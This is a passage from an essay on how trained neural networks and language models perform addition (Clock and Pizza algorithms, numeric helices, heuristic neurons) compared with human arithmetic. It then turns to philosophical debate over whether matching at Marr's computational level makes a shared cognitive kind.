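However, the moduli in the experiments so far, such as 113 and 59, are prime, so they have no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosen the definition of a coset. With a modulus of 66, a wave at frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and so on are all at its peaks. With a modulus of 67, it repeats every 6.09 numbers, so 6 is 5.4° off the peak, 12 is 10.7° off, and the gap keeps growing. An approximate coset consists of the numbers that can be reached within a limited number of steps of 6 in either direction. Its members have similar values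 on the wave, rather than the identical values of a true coset.

The abstract algorithm is then to pick a few frequencies, find the approximate coset that contains the answer at each one, and choose the number that belongs to all of these cosets. The earlier example of 55 + 71 modulo 113 fits this description. At frequency 14, the wrong answer, 21, scored almost as high as the right answer, 13, because the two are one step apart in an approximate coset. Frequencies 35 and 52 then ruled out 21.

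McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard method for searching a network of connected points, which counts as one algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a queue or a linked list. They place their abstract algorithm at Marr's computational level. That seems one level too high, since a lookup table computes the same function without combining any cosets. Their description covers part of how the network adds and leaves out the details that distinguish Clock from Pizza.

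### Testing the prediction

McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from all the others, where n is the modulus. To give the right answer an even chance of beating every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score, their formula gives 4 frequencies for a modulus of 113, 6 for 1,130 and 8 for 11,300. Nanda and colleagues' networks, which had a modulus of 113, used between three and five.

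McCracken and colleagues tested this by training networks on prime and composite moduli that spanned several orders of magnitude. The number of frequencies a network used closely followed a logarithmic curve in transformers with fixed or ordinary attention and in networks without attention. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every available frequency, about n/2 of them, just as He and colleagues' network used all 11 of its frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or a learned embedding cuts the number so sharply.

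They also replaced neurons with idealised ones, each responding to the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. In networks without attention, they could do this in every layer and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, this worked in the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b.

These results support a common description of the networks, but some of the results would also hold under a rival description. The proof about log n assumes scores that are sums of cosines, as the Clock's are, so a Clock with several random frequencies would pass the same test. McCracken and colleagues also prove that first-layer neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any wave would satisfy this theorem. The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. In the example above, a wave at frequency 11 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 form an approximate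 coset.

A result for the modulus 66 is more informative because networks of every type were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets than other frequencies, and the Clock and Pizza formulas give no reason to expect this. Even so, the networks often learned only one such frequency alongside several ordinary ones.

### The shape of the activity

Most of the same researchers then compared the two kinds of transformer more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped neurons by frequency and recorded each neuron's total input, before the activation rule, for each of the 3,481 sums modulo 59. Within a group, each sum is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the points together form a shape. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the points would form a circle, with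 sums that have the same answer at the same place. Averaging the two numbers' positions would give a filled disc. If the neurons' inputs kept the two positions separate, the shape would be a torus, like the surface of a doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that, for idealised neurons, the shape is a disc if each neuron has the same phase for both numbers, and a torus if the two phases are independent. A circle is impossible in either case.

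Both kinds of transformer had discs. A Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues had a disc nearly identical to that of their published Pizza network. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added or passed through attention, had tori. Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons in both kinds of transformer tended to respond most strongly when the two numbers were equal or close. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.03 in this respect, and each differed from the side-by-side networks by at least 0.17.

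Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock does not occur naturally. In a shorter version of the argument, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, they add that both kinds of transformer combine Pizza-like neurons in the first layer with Clock-like waves in later layers and in the scores. Their account conflicts less with Nanda and colleagues' evidence than it may seem to, because that evidence was weakest for the multiplication.

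But the two kinds of transformer are not identical. Even the difference of 0.03 is statistically significant. On Zhong and colleagues' gradient measurement, which compares the responses to changes in the two embeddings, the distance between the two kinds is 0.78, not much less than the 0.97 between transformers with ordinary attention and plain networks that simply add the embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim that the two kinds are very close on every measure is therefore too strong, although they are right that neither of the older measurements always separates them.

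Researchers also still use the distinction. Sager and colleagues (November 2026) checked their networks for signs of the Pizza algorithm and found none. We would expect this from the work on shapes, since their networks receive the two numbers side by side.

### Choosing a grain

This dispute is partly a factual one about whether, in particular networks, ordinary attention has already added the angles by the time the neurons receive them. It appears that mostly it has not. The rest is about grain, meaning how much detail a description includes. The table compares transformers that use ordinary attention with those that use fixed attention at five grains.

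| What the description includes | Do the two kinds match? |
|---|---|
| Only the sums and their answers | Yes, and a lookup table matches them too |
| Several frequencies that jointly single out an answer | Yes, and a lookup table no longer matches |
| The shape of the first-layer neurons' inputs | Yes, mostly discs, but side-by-side networks differ |
| The response to changing each number's embedding | No, on average, though the two kinds overlap |
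| The exact frequencies | No, and two runs of one design can also differ |

Zhong and colleagues' published networks thus count as running two algorithms at one grain of description and one algorithm at another, though their weights are unchanged. Researchers can answer the question at each grain by measurement, but measurement can't settle which grain "same algorithm" refers to.

Different grains of description are useful for different things, so usefulness does not settle the question either. The finer distinction between Clock and Pizza predicts which sums a network will get wrong when it loses some of its circles. The coarser description explains why the number of frequencies grows so slowly, and it may extend to other tasks. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional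 version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem in networks trained on a related family of operations.

Sager and colleagues found that differences finer than the one between Clock and Pizza can matter. By changing how training distributes the learning signal among neurons, they produced networks that, by their checks, all used the same Fourier-based algorithm. Some of these networks spread the work over the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, and others over about 254. The more spread-out networks were more robust to random deletion of neurons, while the more concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast. Someone who wants to predict the effects of damage or further training therefore has a reason to put these networks in different categories, even though they share an algorithm by Sager and colleagues' definition.

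Philosophers have proposed principled ways to choose a grain, the level of detail at which algorithms are compared. The claim that a network and a child add by different algorithms is incomplete without a grain, because the grain determines whether even two transformers that differ only in their attention share an algorithm.

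## How do language models add, and how do people?

Researchers have found that several language models represent numbers on circles, as small networks trained only on modular addition do. Circles suit modular addition because its numbers wrap round. They are less expected in language models, because ordinary addition doesn't wrap and the models pick it up while learning to predict text.

### Numbers on a helix

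Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models read each number from 0 to 99 as a single token, the unit of text that a language model handles, so 59 is one symbol rather than a 5 followed by a 9.

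When Kantamneni and Tegmark broke GPT-J's activity for the numbers 0 to 360 into waves, the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27. For numbers below 100, the activity also had a part that rose roughly in a straight line. A line and a circle of period 10 together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and adding ten moves one full turn up it. Their full formula has one line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so it describes each number by nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle. They included the period of 100 partly because that wave was large and partly because people count in tens.

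To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum, replaced its activity for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. Substituting GPT-J's real activity for the new number raised the score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, and the four circles without the line raised it by 6.83. The nine directions in which the real activity varied most, a demanding comparison, raised it by 6.13, and a formula using powers of the number raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. The circles therefore carry most of what GPT-J needs for addition.

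A few of GPT-J's attention heads then copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of their performance.

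Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles on the four circles would add as follows:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | What the total shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

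The line can separate 95 from 195. As in the small networks, the extra circles rule out nearby wrong answers. 94 and 96 are only 3.6° from 95 on the largest circle, but both are even and neither ends in 5.

The name "Clock" goes slightly beyond the evidence. The Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in how they combine two helices into one, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step, just as Nanda and colleagues could not fully identify the multiplication in their small network. The experiments do support the coarser description, in which several circles together determine the answer. That description may still be incomplete, because the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and in GPT-J the helix did worse than the nine-direction comparison on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

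### Six months after August

Language models also represent months and weekdays on circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, for a question like "what month is six months after August?", Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not use a Clock with twelve positions, which would be the obvious method.

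Their main evidence comes from swapping activity between prompts at layer 18. When they put the activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, activity from the August question made Llama complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. These swaps produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never produced a month. Questions with the sums 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both mean September, so at layer 18 Llama had not yet converted the sum to a month.

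The swaps also help to explain Llama's mistakes. Llama often failed on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", but in 63% of swaps from month questions it got wrong, the activity still contained the right sum (30 in this example). In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Feucht and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in this layer's activity, both for plain sums and for tasks with months, weekdays and hours. They trained simple detectors for these waves on plain sums only, then used them to shift the waves in the other tasks. The answers changed as predicted, but the researchers had to enlarge the waves to ten times their natural size, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else.

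In layer 18 of Llama, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching those two off made Llama give more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

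Goodfire, the interpretability company where some of this work was done, summarizes it in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The summary describes the groups as solving small problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, one group computes the remainder after dividing by 2, which is 0, another computes the remainder after dividing by 5, which is 4, and so on. Those two remainders determine the last digit, 4, as in the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem.

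So Llama answers a question about a twelve-month cycle without doing addition modulo 12. It got 82% of month questions right when the interval was a year or less, but it could not do explicit modular arithmetic with the moduli 7, 12 and 24. Testing it only on month questions would have given a misleading picture of what it can do. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that go forward in time, and they caution against assuming that other models work the same way.

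### Separate paths and rules of thumb

Researchers at Anthropic traced how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to their summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model uses parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and another that works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. The path for the last digit relies on something like a memorised table. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

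When asked how it got 95, the model described a different method, which was to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This is a good description of how people add 36 and 59. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding without writing out the steps.

The paths resemble the circles, since a circle with a long period gives a number's rough size and one with a period of 10 gives its last digit. But the studies used different models and methods, so the idea that they describe the same mechanism is a conjecture.

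Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give what looks like a rival account of four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than with a single algorithm or by memorising all the answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder on division. No rule is enough by itself, but many of them together raise the score of the right answer.

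In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for accurate arithmetic, and 91% of these matched at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that type applied to, and by less on other problems. The partial drop fits the theory, because the other rules still support the right answer.

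This may not conflict with the helix. If a neuron is active for every answer ending in 5, its activity matches a rule about last digits, but it also matches a wave with period 10. The activity of a neuron that responds to a range of answers may match part of a longer wave. The choice between "Clock" and "bag of heuristics" is then partly a choice between describing what the neurons compute jointly and describing what each does individually. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

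They also point out that a robust algorithm would get every sum right, whereas Llama 3 8B makes mistakes. The mistakes are weak evidence that it has no algorithm, because a child who sometimes forgets to carry still uses column addition. Their analysis of the mistakes is more informative. The model had at least as many relevant rules for the problems it got wrong as for those it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, the rules together gave the right answer slightly less support.

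A third description sounds more like school arithmetic. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. ("Modular" here means made of separate parts.) In one example, as the model added 347 and 231, the researchers replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity for 261 + 512, which makes 773. This changed only the last digit of the answer, from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the larger Llama 3 70B, at 15% to 33.5%.

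These models read and write a three-digit number as one token, so the input doesn't force them to separate the columns. They still do, like a person adding on paper. But the models work on all the columns at once, while a person works through them in order. That order makes no difference for the sums in the main experiments, because they had no carries and the columns were therefore independent.

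### Longer sums, newer models and written working

Models that write a sum one digit at a time from the left must account for each carry before they write the digits in the columns that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small model, does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

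In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Together they are worth 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the first digit of the answer is 6 (651 in full). In Qwen's last layer, the activity varied smoothly with the carry's value before rounding down (1.51 here), and errors were most common when that value was close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.98 and the model's estimate is 1.01, it carries 1 when it should carry 0, and the digit is one too high.

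*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes a simpler rule: models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 3 unless the units produce a carry. The units add up to 12, so the answer is 402, but a model that looks only at the tens has to guess the first digit. People who add in their head from left to right have the same problem, which adding on paper from right to left avoids.

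Newer models do not always rely on circles. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found the directions in a model's activity that control its answers to sums, then tested those most closely aligned with Fourier features. Eleven such directions recovered about 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a Google model from 2026. Direct attempts to change the answers by shifting the waves worked 52% of the time in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma. Gemma's activity contains waves, but they do not determine its answers on their own. The claim that language models add with sines and cosines is therefore well supported for a few older models but doubtful for language models in general.

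Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues found that it works out the whole answer first. Part of its activity controls the digit it is about to write, and another part holds the complete result for later. When the answer was 52, for example, they replaced only the stored result with one for another number starting with 5, such as 57. The model still wrote 5 first, but in 77.6% of cases its top choice for the next digit came from the substituted number.

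For these tests, Juan and colleagues switched off Gemma's thinking mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Current models can usually do this, and many can also call a calculator or write and run a short program. A model that writes out a column addition follows the school algorithm in its written steps, but it still has to produce each small sum, such as 6 + 9, by some internal method. With a calculator, the model only has to choose the operation and copy the numbers correctly. One model may therefore add in several ways, and most of the findings about circles concern answers given immediately.

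### How people add

People also have several methods. Young children often begin by counting out both numbers. Later they count on from the larger one, so that 3 + 8 becomes "nine, ten, eleven". They learn to split numbers into easier parts, turning 8 + 6 into 8 + 2 + 4, and with practice they remember many answers. For larger numbers, people can use column addition on paper or a shortcut in their heads, such as 36 + 60 − 1 for 36 + 59.

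Psychologists have used response times to tell these methods apart. Guy Groen and John Parkman, in *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972), found that six- and seven-year-olds took about 0.4 seconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they were counting on from the larger one. For adults, the increase was about 0.02 seconds, far too short for counting in words, so Groen and Parkman concluded that adults mostly recall the answers. Adults are still slower on larger sums, and psychologists disagree about why. The usual explanation is that people practise larger sums less and confuse them more easily, but Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot argued in 2013 that, for very small sums, adults may be counting too fast to notice.

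Average times can hide the variety of methods people use. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Robert Siegler studied children aged roughly five to eight. Their average times fitted the counting-on model very well, which suggested that they all used that method nearly all the time. But when Siegler asked the children how they had solved each problem, they reported counting on only about a third of the time. Their times on those problems fitted the model even better than the averages did, and their times on the others fitted it poorly. Siegler's other work showed that a child may solve the same problem in different ways on different days.

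Adults also vary in how they add. In a 1996 study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues, university students reported recalling the answer to only about 70% of single-digit sums. For the rest, they said they mostly split the numbers up or counted.

Siegler's result also shows that children's accounts of their methods can be informative, since the accounts predicted how long each answer took. By contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did not match what researchers found inside it. This contrast has limits, because a child who says "I just knew it" correctly reports recalling the answer but does not explain how recall works.

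Few people do modular arithmetic as such, so it was useful to Sian Beilock and colleagues, who study why people perform badly under pressure. In *More on the Fragility of Performance* (2004), they asked students to judge statements such as "51 ≡ 19 (mod 4)", which means that 51 and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by 4. The students were taught to subtract 19 from 51, giving 32, and check whether 4 divides the result exactly. Pressure made them worse at hard problems they had not practised, but not at ones they had seen many times, presumably because they could remember the answers. These experiments cannot show how people would do modular arithmetic on their own, because the students had been taught a method.

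Nanda and colleagues' network went from memorising to calculating. The students Beilock studied changed in the opposite direction, from calculating to remembering, as do children who count before they know their sums by heart. For a person, remembering an answer is usually quicker and takes less attention than working it out.

### Is the network's method alien?

Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the decimal digits people add with are a periodic code, as sines and cosines are. The units digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100, so 36 and 136 have the same last two digits and also the same positions on circles with periods of 10 and 100. On this view, the helix is close to a smooth version of ordinary decimal notation.

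The periods seem to come from the numbers people write. The small networks' frequencies varied with their random starting weights, while language models repeatedly arrive at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found these periods in many kinds of language model, in older systems that represent single words, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. This is probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

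However, a model can have a wave with the right period without having a usable code for numbers. Fu and colleagues trained an older type of network, an LSTM, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but a simple classifier could usually read a number's last digit from the transformer's representation and not from the LSTM's. When they replaced every number in the text at random while keeping the overall frequencies, the transformer's waves survived, but the classifier could no longer read the last digit. So the frequency of numbers in human writing explains the periods, but a model needs more than frequency to learn a code it can calculate with. It can learn one from the way numbers occur together and with particular words, or from practice at sums with numbers several tokens long.

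Brains also have periodic codes. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that mammals use in navigation. Each grid cell becomes active when a moving rat reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places, which form a triangular grid across the floor. Different groups of cells have different spacings. The activity of one group repeats with each step of its grid, so it narrows the rat's position only to a set of regularly spaced places. Several groups together can single out one place, much as several circles single out a number.

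Ila Fiete, Yoram Burak and Ted Brookings worked out the arithmetic of this code in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (2008). They compared it to writing a number as a set of remainders. When the rat takes a step, each group of grid cells can add the step to its own record of position, without passing a carry to the others. In this sense, a rat's brain may do something quite like adding angles. Grid cells are evidence that brains can use periodic codes for some quantities. Researchers have also found grid-like activity in people, but that does not show that anyone uses grid cells to add 36 and 59.

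Some human shortcuts resemble the models' partial methods more directly. Lester Krueger and Elizabeth Hallford found in 1984 that people reject a false sum faster when its answer is odd and should be even, or the reverse. A circle with period 2 would represent the same distinction. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with severe brain damage who knew that 2 + 2 = 9 was wrong but accepted 2 + 2 = 5. He seemed to have kept a sense of approximate size while losing exact arithmetic, so Claude's combination of a rough estimate and an exact digit is not foreign to people in principle.

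People and language models differ more clearly in carrying. The tens digit stays the same for ten numbers and then jumps, so the tens digit of a sum depends on whether the units add up to ten or more. On a circle with period 100, 36 and 59 are at 129.6° and 212.4°, and adding those angles gives the position of 95 without any information from the circle with period 10. Because position on the circle changes smoothly, carrying is unnecessary, but the angles must be precise. This difference applies only to sums that a model completes in a single step. A model that writes a long answer digit by digit has to handle carries again, as Qwen does.

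Timing differs as well. A person usually works through a long sum in steps, holding intermediate results in memory, and takes longer over larger numbers. A model that answers at once does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a larger sum takes no more steps if the answer is a single token. But all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models were less accurate with larger numbers. Beckmann and Queloz think language models generally diverge from human thinking by using many different mechanisms in parallel. This seems right for multi-digit addition, although people who notice that an answer has the wrong parity are evidently using more than one procedure too.

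How much the methods differ also depends on which parts are compared. Counting on and column addition are sequences of steps that a person can often report, and each step takes a noticeable fraction of a second. The helix is part of what happens within a single step of a language model. Its human counterpart would be whatever the brain does when someone simply remembers that 6 + 9 is 15, and nobody has worked that out in nearly as much detail as for GPT-J or Llama. The evidence shows that people do not consciously add angles and that their multi-digit methods usually have a different structure, but it does not show what code the brain uses to recall a single-digit sum.

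## Is computing the same function for the same reason enough for a shared kind?

If what a system computes, and why, determines its cognitive kind, then GPT-J and a person would share a capacity for addition as long as both computed the same function for the same reason. It would not matter that GPT-J adds with waves while people carry digits or recall answers. The fullest defence of a view like this is Khalidi's *Cognitive Ontology* (2023), which examines which of cognitive scientists' categories correspond to real kinds.

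### Khalidi's argument

For Khalidi, a kind is a cluster of causally connected properties, and which properties matter depends on what scientists are trying to explain. Khalidi describes cognitive science as explaining how creatures use information flexibly to deal with their natural and social surroundings. That requires saying what a capacity enables a creature to do and why the creature has it. Marr asked these questions at the computational level, so Khalidi concludes that researchers should approach cognition from that level.

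He adds that cognitive scientists often classify cognitive kinds by a creature's history and environment, whereas neuroscientists mostly classify by mechanisms inside the head. These classifications need not match, so one cognitive kind may correspond to several kinds of brain activity, and one kind of brain activity to several cognitive kinds. A difference in mechanism would then be a poor reason to deny that two systems share a capacity.

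The chapter *Concepts* (2023) applies this to concepts, of which psychologists have two main theories. In prototype theory, a concept is a weighted list of typical features, and something counts as a bird if it matches enough of them. In the "theory theory", a concept is part of a person's beliefs about how the world works. Both have experimental support. People classify typical examples fastest, which fits prototype theory. But Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that someone had shaved, dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a smelly sac, and asked what animal it now was. Most younger children called it a skunk, while most older ones called it a raccoon, apparently relying on beliefs about what makes an animal the kind it is.

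Khalidi thinks the two theories describe different things. A prototype belongs to an algorithm for recognising things quickly. Having a concept proper belongs to the computational level, because it concerns what the concept lets someone do and how they came to have it. Psychologists credit three- to five-year-olds with the concept of an animal partly because these children ask different questions about unfamiliar animals than about unfamiliar artefacts, such as where an animal lives and what an artefact is for. Although the children know far less about animals than adults do, psychologists don't credit them with a cruder concept instead. Khalidi's explanation is that children deal with the same animals as adults and are on their way to using the word as adults do.

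Abilities still play some part in whether a person has a concept. Someone who had come across plenty of apples but believed that they were brown and starchy and grew underground would not normally count as having the concept of an apple. Khalidi accepts that some borderline cases have no right answer.

Arithmetic seems to fit this pattern. A six-year-old who counts on from the larger number and an adult who remembers the answer use different methods, but psychologists describe both as adding and treat counting on as a stage on the way to remembering.

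### Objections to the argument

The Brains Blog, a philosophy of mind website, held a symposium on the book. In his commentary, also called *Concepts*, Joseph McCaffrey objects that levels cannot separate kinds in this way, because one could describe any successful theory of concepts at all three. Khalidi replied that prototypes and concepts really are different. Children can recognise living things by their self-directed movement long before they have the concept *alive*, usually at about ten, so recognising living things and understanding life are two capacities. But each capacity has a function and an algorithm, so the difference between them is not one of level.

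The example also makes history look less important than Khalidi suggests. Five-year-olds live among the same living things as adults and are on course to acquire the adult versions of both *animal* and *alive*. Psychologists credit them with *animal* but not *alive*, because they do not yet distinguish being alive from being active or real. The children's surroundings and prospects are the same for both concepts, so the difference must lie in what they can do.

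Zina Ward, in *The Individuation of Cognitive Kinds*, separates evidence that something belongs to a kind from what makes it belong. A rumbling stomach is evidence of hunger, but it isn't what makes someone hungry. A child's likely future may be good evidence that she already has a concept without being part of what it is to have one. Ward's test is to keep everything in the head fixed, change the history or the environment, and see whether the state is still present. Khalidi replied that external factors are also at work when people differ inside the head but share the same surroundings and the same concept. Ward pointed out that a kind could survive those differences even if it depended only on what is in the head. This seems right, since two calculators with different circuits can both add, and we can say so without knowing their histories.

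Ward also argued that a capacity can have an evolved function without being defined by it, and Khalidi agreed. Bird wings and aeroplane wings can be classified together for some purposes and separately for others. Khalidi maintains that researchers who study cognition often choose to classify by history, since it helps to know what a capacity evolved for. In a review of the book, Figdor (2023) doubts that this distinguishes cognitive kinds from neural ones, since neuroscientists also rely on history, because a human brain is a primate brain by descent.

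Another of Khalidi's cases is episodic memory, which he takes to be an evolved capacity for preserving information about particular past events. Javier Gomez-Lavin, in *What's (episodic) memory good for anyway?*, suggests that it may only be one aspect of a general ability to think about and imagine the past and future. Khalidi's reply relies partly on double dissociations, in which some patients lose one capacity but keep another, while other patients show the reverse. Andonovski and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating episodic memory*, defend episodic memory by pointing to mechanisms and representations that seem specific to it. Both defences appeal to facts from below the computational level, which in Ward's terms may be mere evidence. But if discovering a single shared mechanism would count against treating episodic memory as a kind, mechanisms cannot be irrelevant to kinds. Khalidi resists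 this argument by suggesting that several capacities may share the same neural resources.

### Two readings of the computational level

Whether a match at Marr's computational level is enough for a shared kind depends on what that level includes. On a thin reading, it includes only the function, meaning which output the system gives for each input. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) adopt this reading in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on whether AI systems could be conscious. They equate the computational level with a system's behaviour, and at that level they place analytic behaviourism, the view that being conscious consists in certain patterns of behaviour. They also mention the system's goal, but their example, sorting a list of names, only restates the function.

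The philosopher Frances Egan defends a more careful version, which Shagrir and Bechtel discuss in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. For Egan, a computational theory specifies only a mathematical function. Marr described the retina's work with a formula that operates on an array of light intensities. On Egan's view, the theory doesn't depend on the numbers standing for light. That interpretation is a "gloss", which connects the mathematics to ordinary descriptions such as detecting edges.

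In *Marr's Levels and Ontology*, Zoe Drayson points out that Khalidi's account may be unable to accommodate this view, since on his account the environment helps determine the kind. Khalidi replied that history and environment give a computational state its definite content. He thinks a description that includes them belongs in any classification because it explains and predicts things.

The full reading also includes why the system computes the function. Shagrir and Bechtel think that Egan captures the "what" very well but leaves out the "why". Marr wrote that zero values in the output of a filter should not yet be called "edges". Calling them edges also depends on a fact about the world, that sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the boundaries of objects.

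Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, give the example of the neural integrator, a brainstem network that helps move the eyes to the right position. It converts signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position by integrating, which means adding up the velocity over time. An eye that turns at 20° a second for a tenth of a second ends up 2° from where it started. This relation between velocity and position holds in the eye itself, and the network computes integration rather than, say, factorisation because integration reproduces the relation. Shagrir's *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010) claims more generally that a function suits a visual task when the relations among the cells resemble the relations among the things they represent.

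This "why" concerns a present match between a function and the world. A device with no history could have that match if someone connected it to a pair of eyes. Khalidi's "why" also includes how the capacity came about, so it is harder for an artificial system to share.

The choice of reading also affects how Marr's levels relate to each other. Chandaria and colleagues treat each level as a less detailed description of the one below, so the parts determine the algorithm and the algorithm determines the function. That works on the thin reading. On the full reading, two devices with identical parts and algorithms can differ at the top level, because one's task may be telling the time and the other's adding up a bill.

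### A table, a network and a careful person

At least three methods get all 12,769 sums modulo 113 right. A lookup table can store an answer for every pair. A network that uses the Clock algorithm can add angles on several circles. A careful person can add the numbers in the ordinary way and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. All three give the same answer for every pair, such as 13 for 55 and 71, so on the thin reading the table, the network and the person have the same capacity.

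That capacity would be a poor basis for predictions. Erasing one entry from the table makes it fail on exactly one sum, while removing one frequency from the network raises its error over the whole set of sums. If the task changes to sums modulo 114, the person can start at once, but the network needs more training and the table needs new entries.

A defender of the thin reading could fairly reply that the person computes a larger function, which takes the modulus as a third input. That distinguishes the person from the table and the network, but not the table from the network, which give the same outputs for the same inputs even though they respond differently to damage.

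Ned Block imagined a much larger table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His target was the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A large enough team could in principle record all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
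3. A simple machine could then look up the conversation so far and type the next recorded sentence.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. The ability to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a system produces its replies.

Block allowed that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagined Martians who behave just like people although their minds reflect different engineering choices, and he thought calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour. Applied to modular addition, it counts against the table but not the network.

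Block objects that his machine only repeats what its programmers thought of. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers came up with that pun. He contrasts it with a machine that has its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems, whose intelligence would be its own even though people had built it. The network does well by this standard, unlike the table, whose answers all came from somewhere else. Nanda and colleagues gave their network about 3,800 answers, and it produced the other 8,900 or so by a method that nobody had programmed into it.

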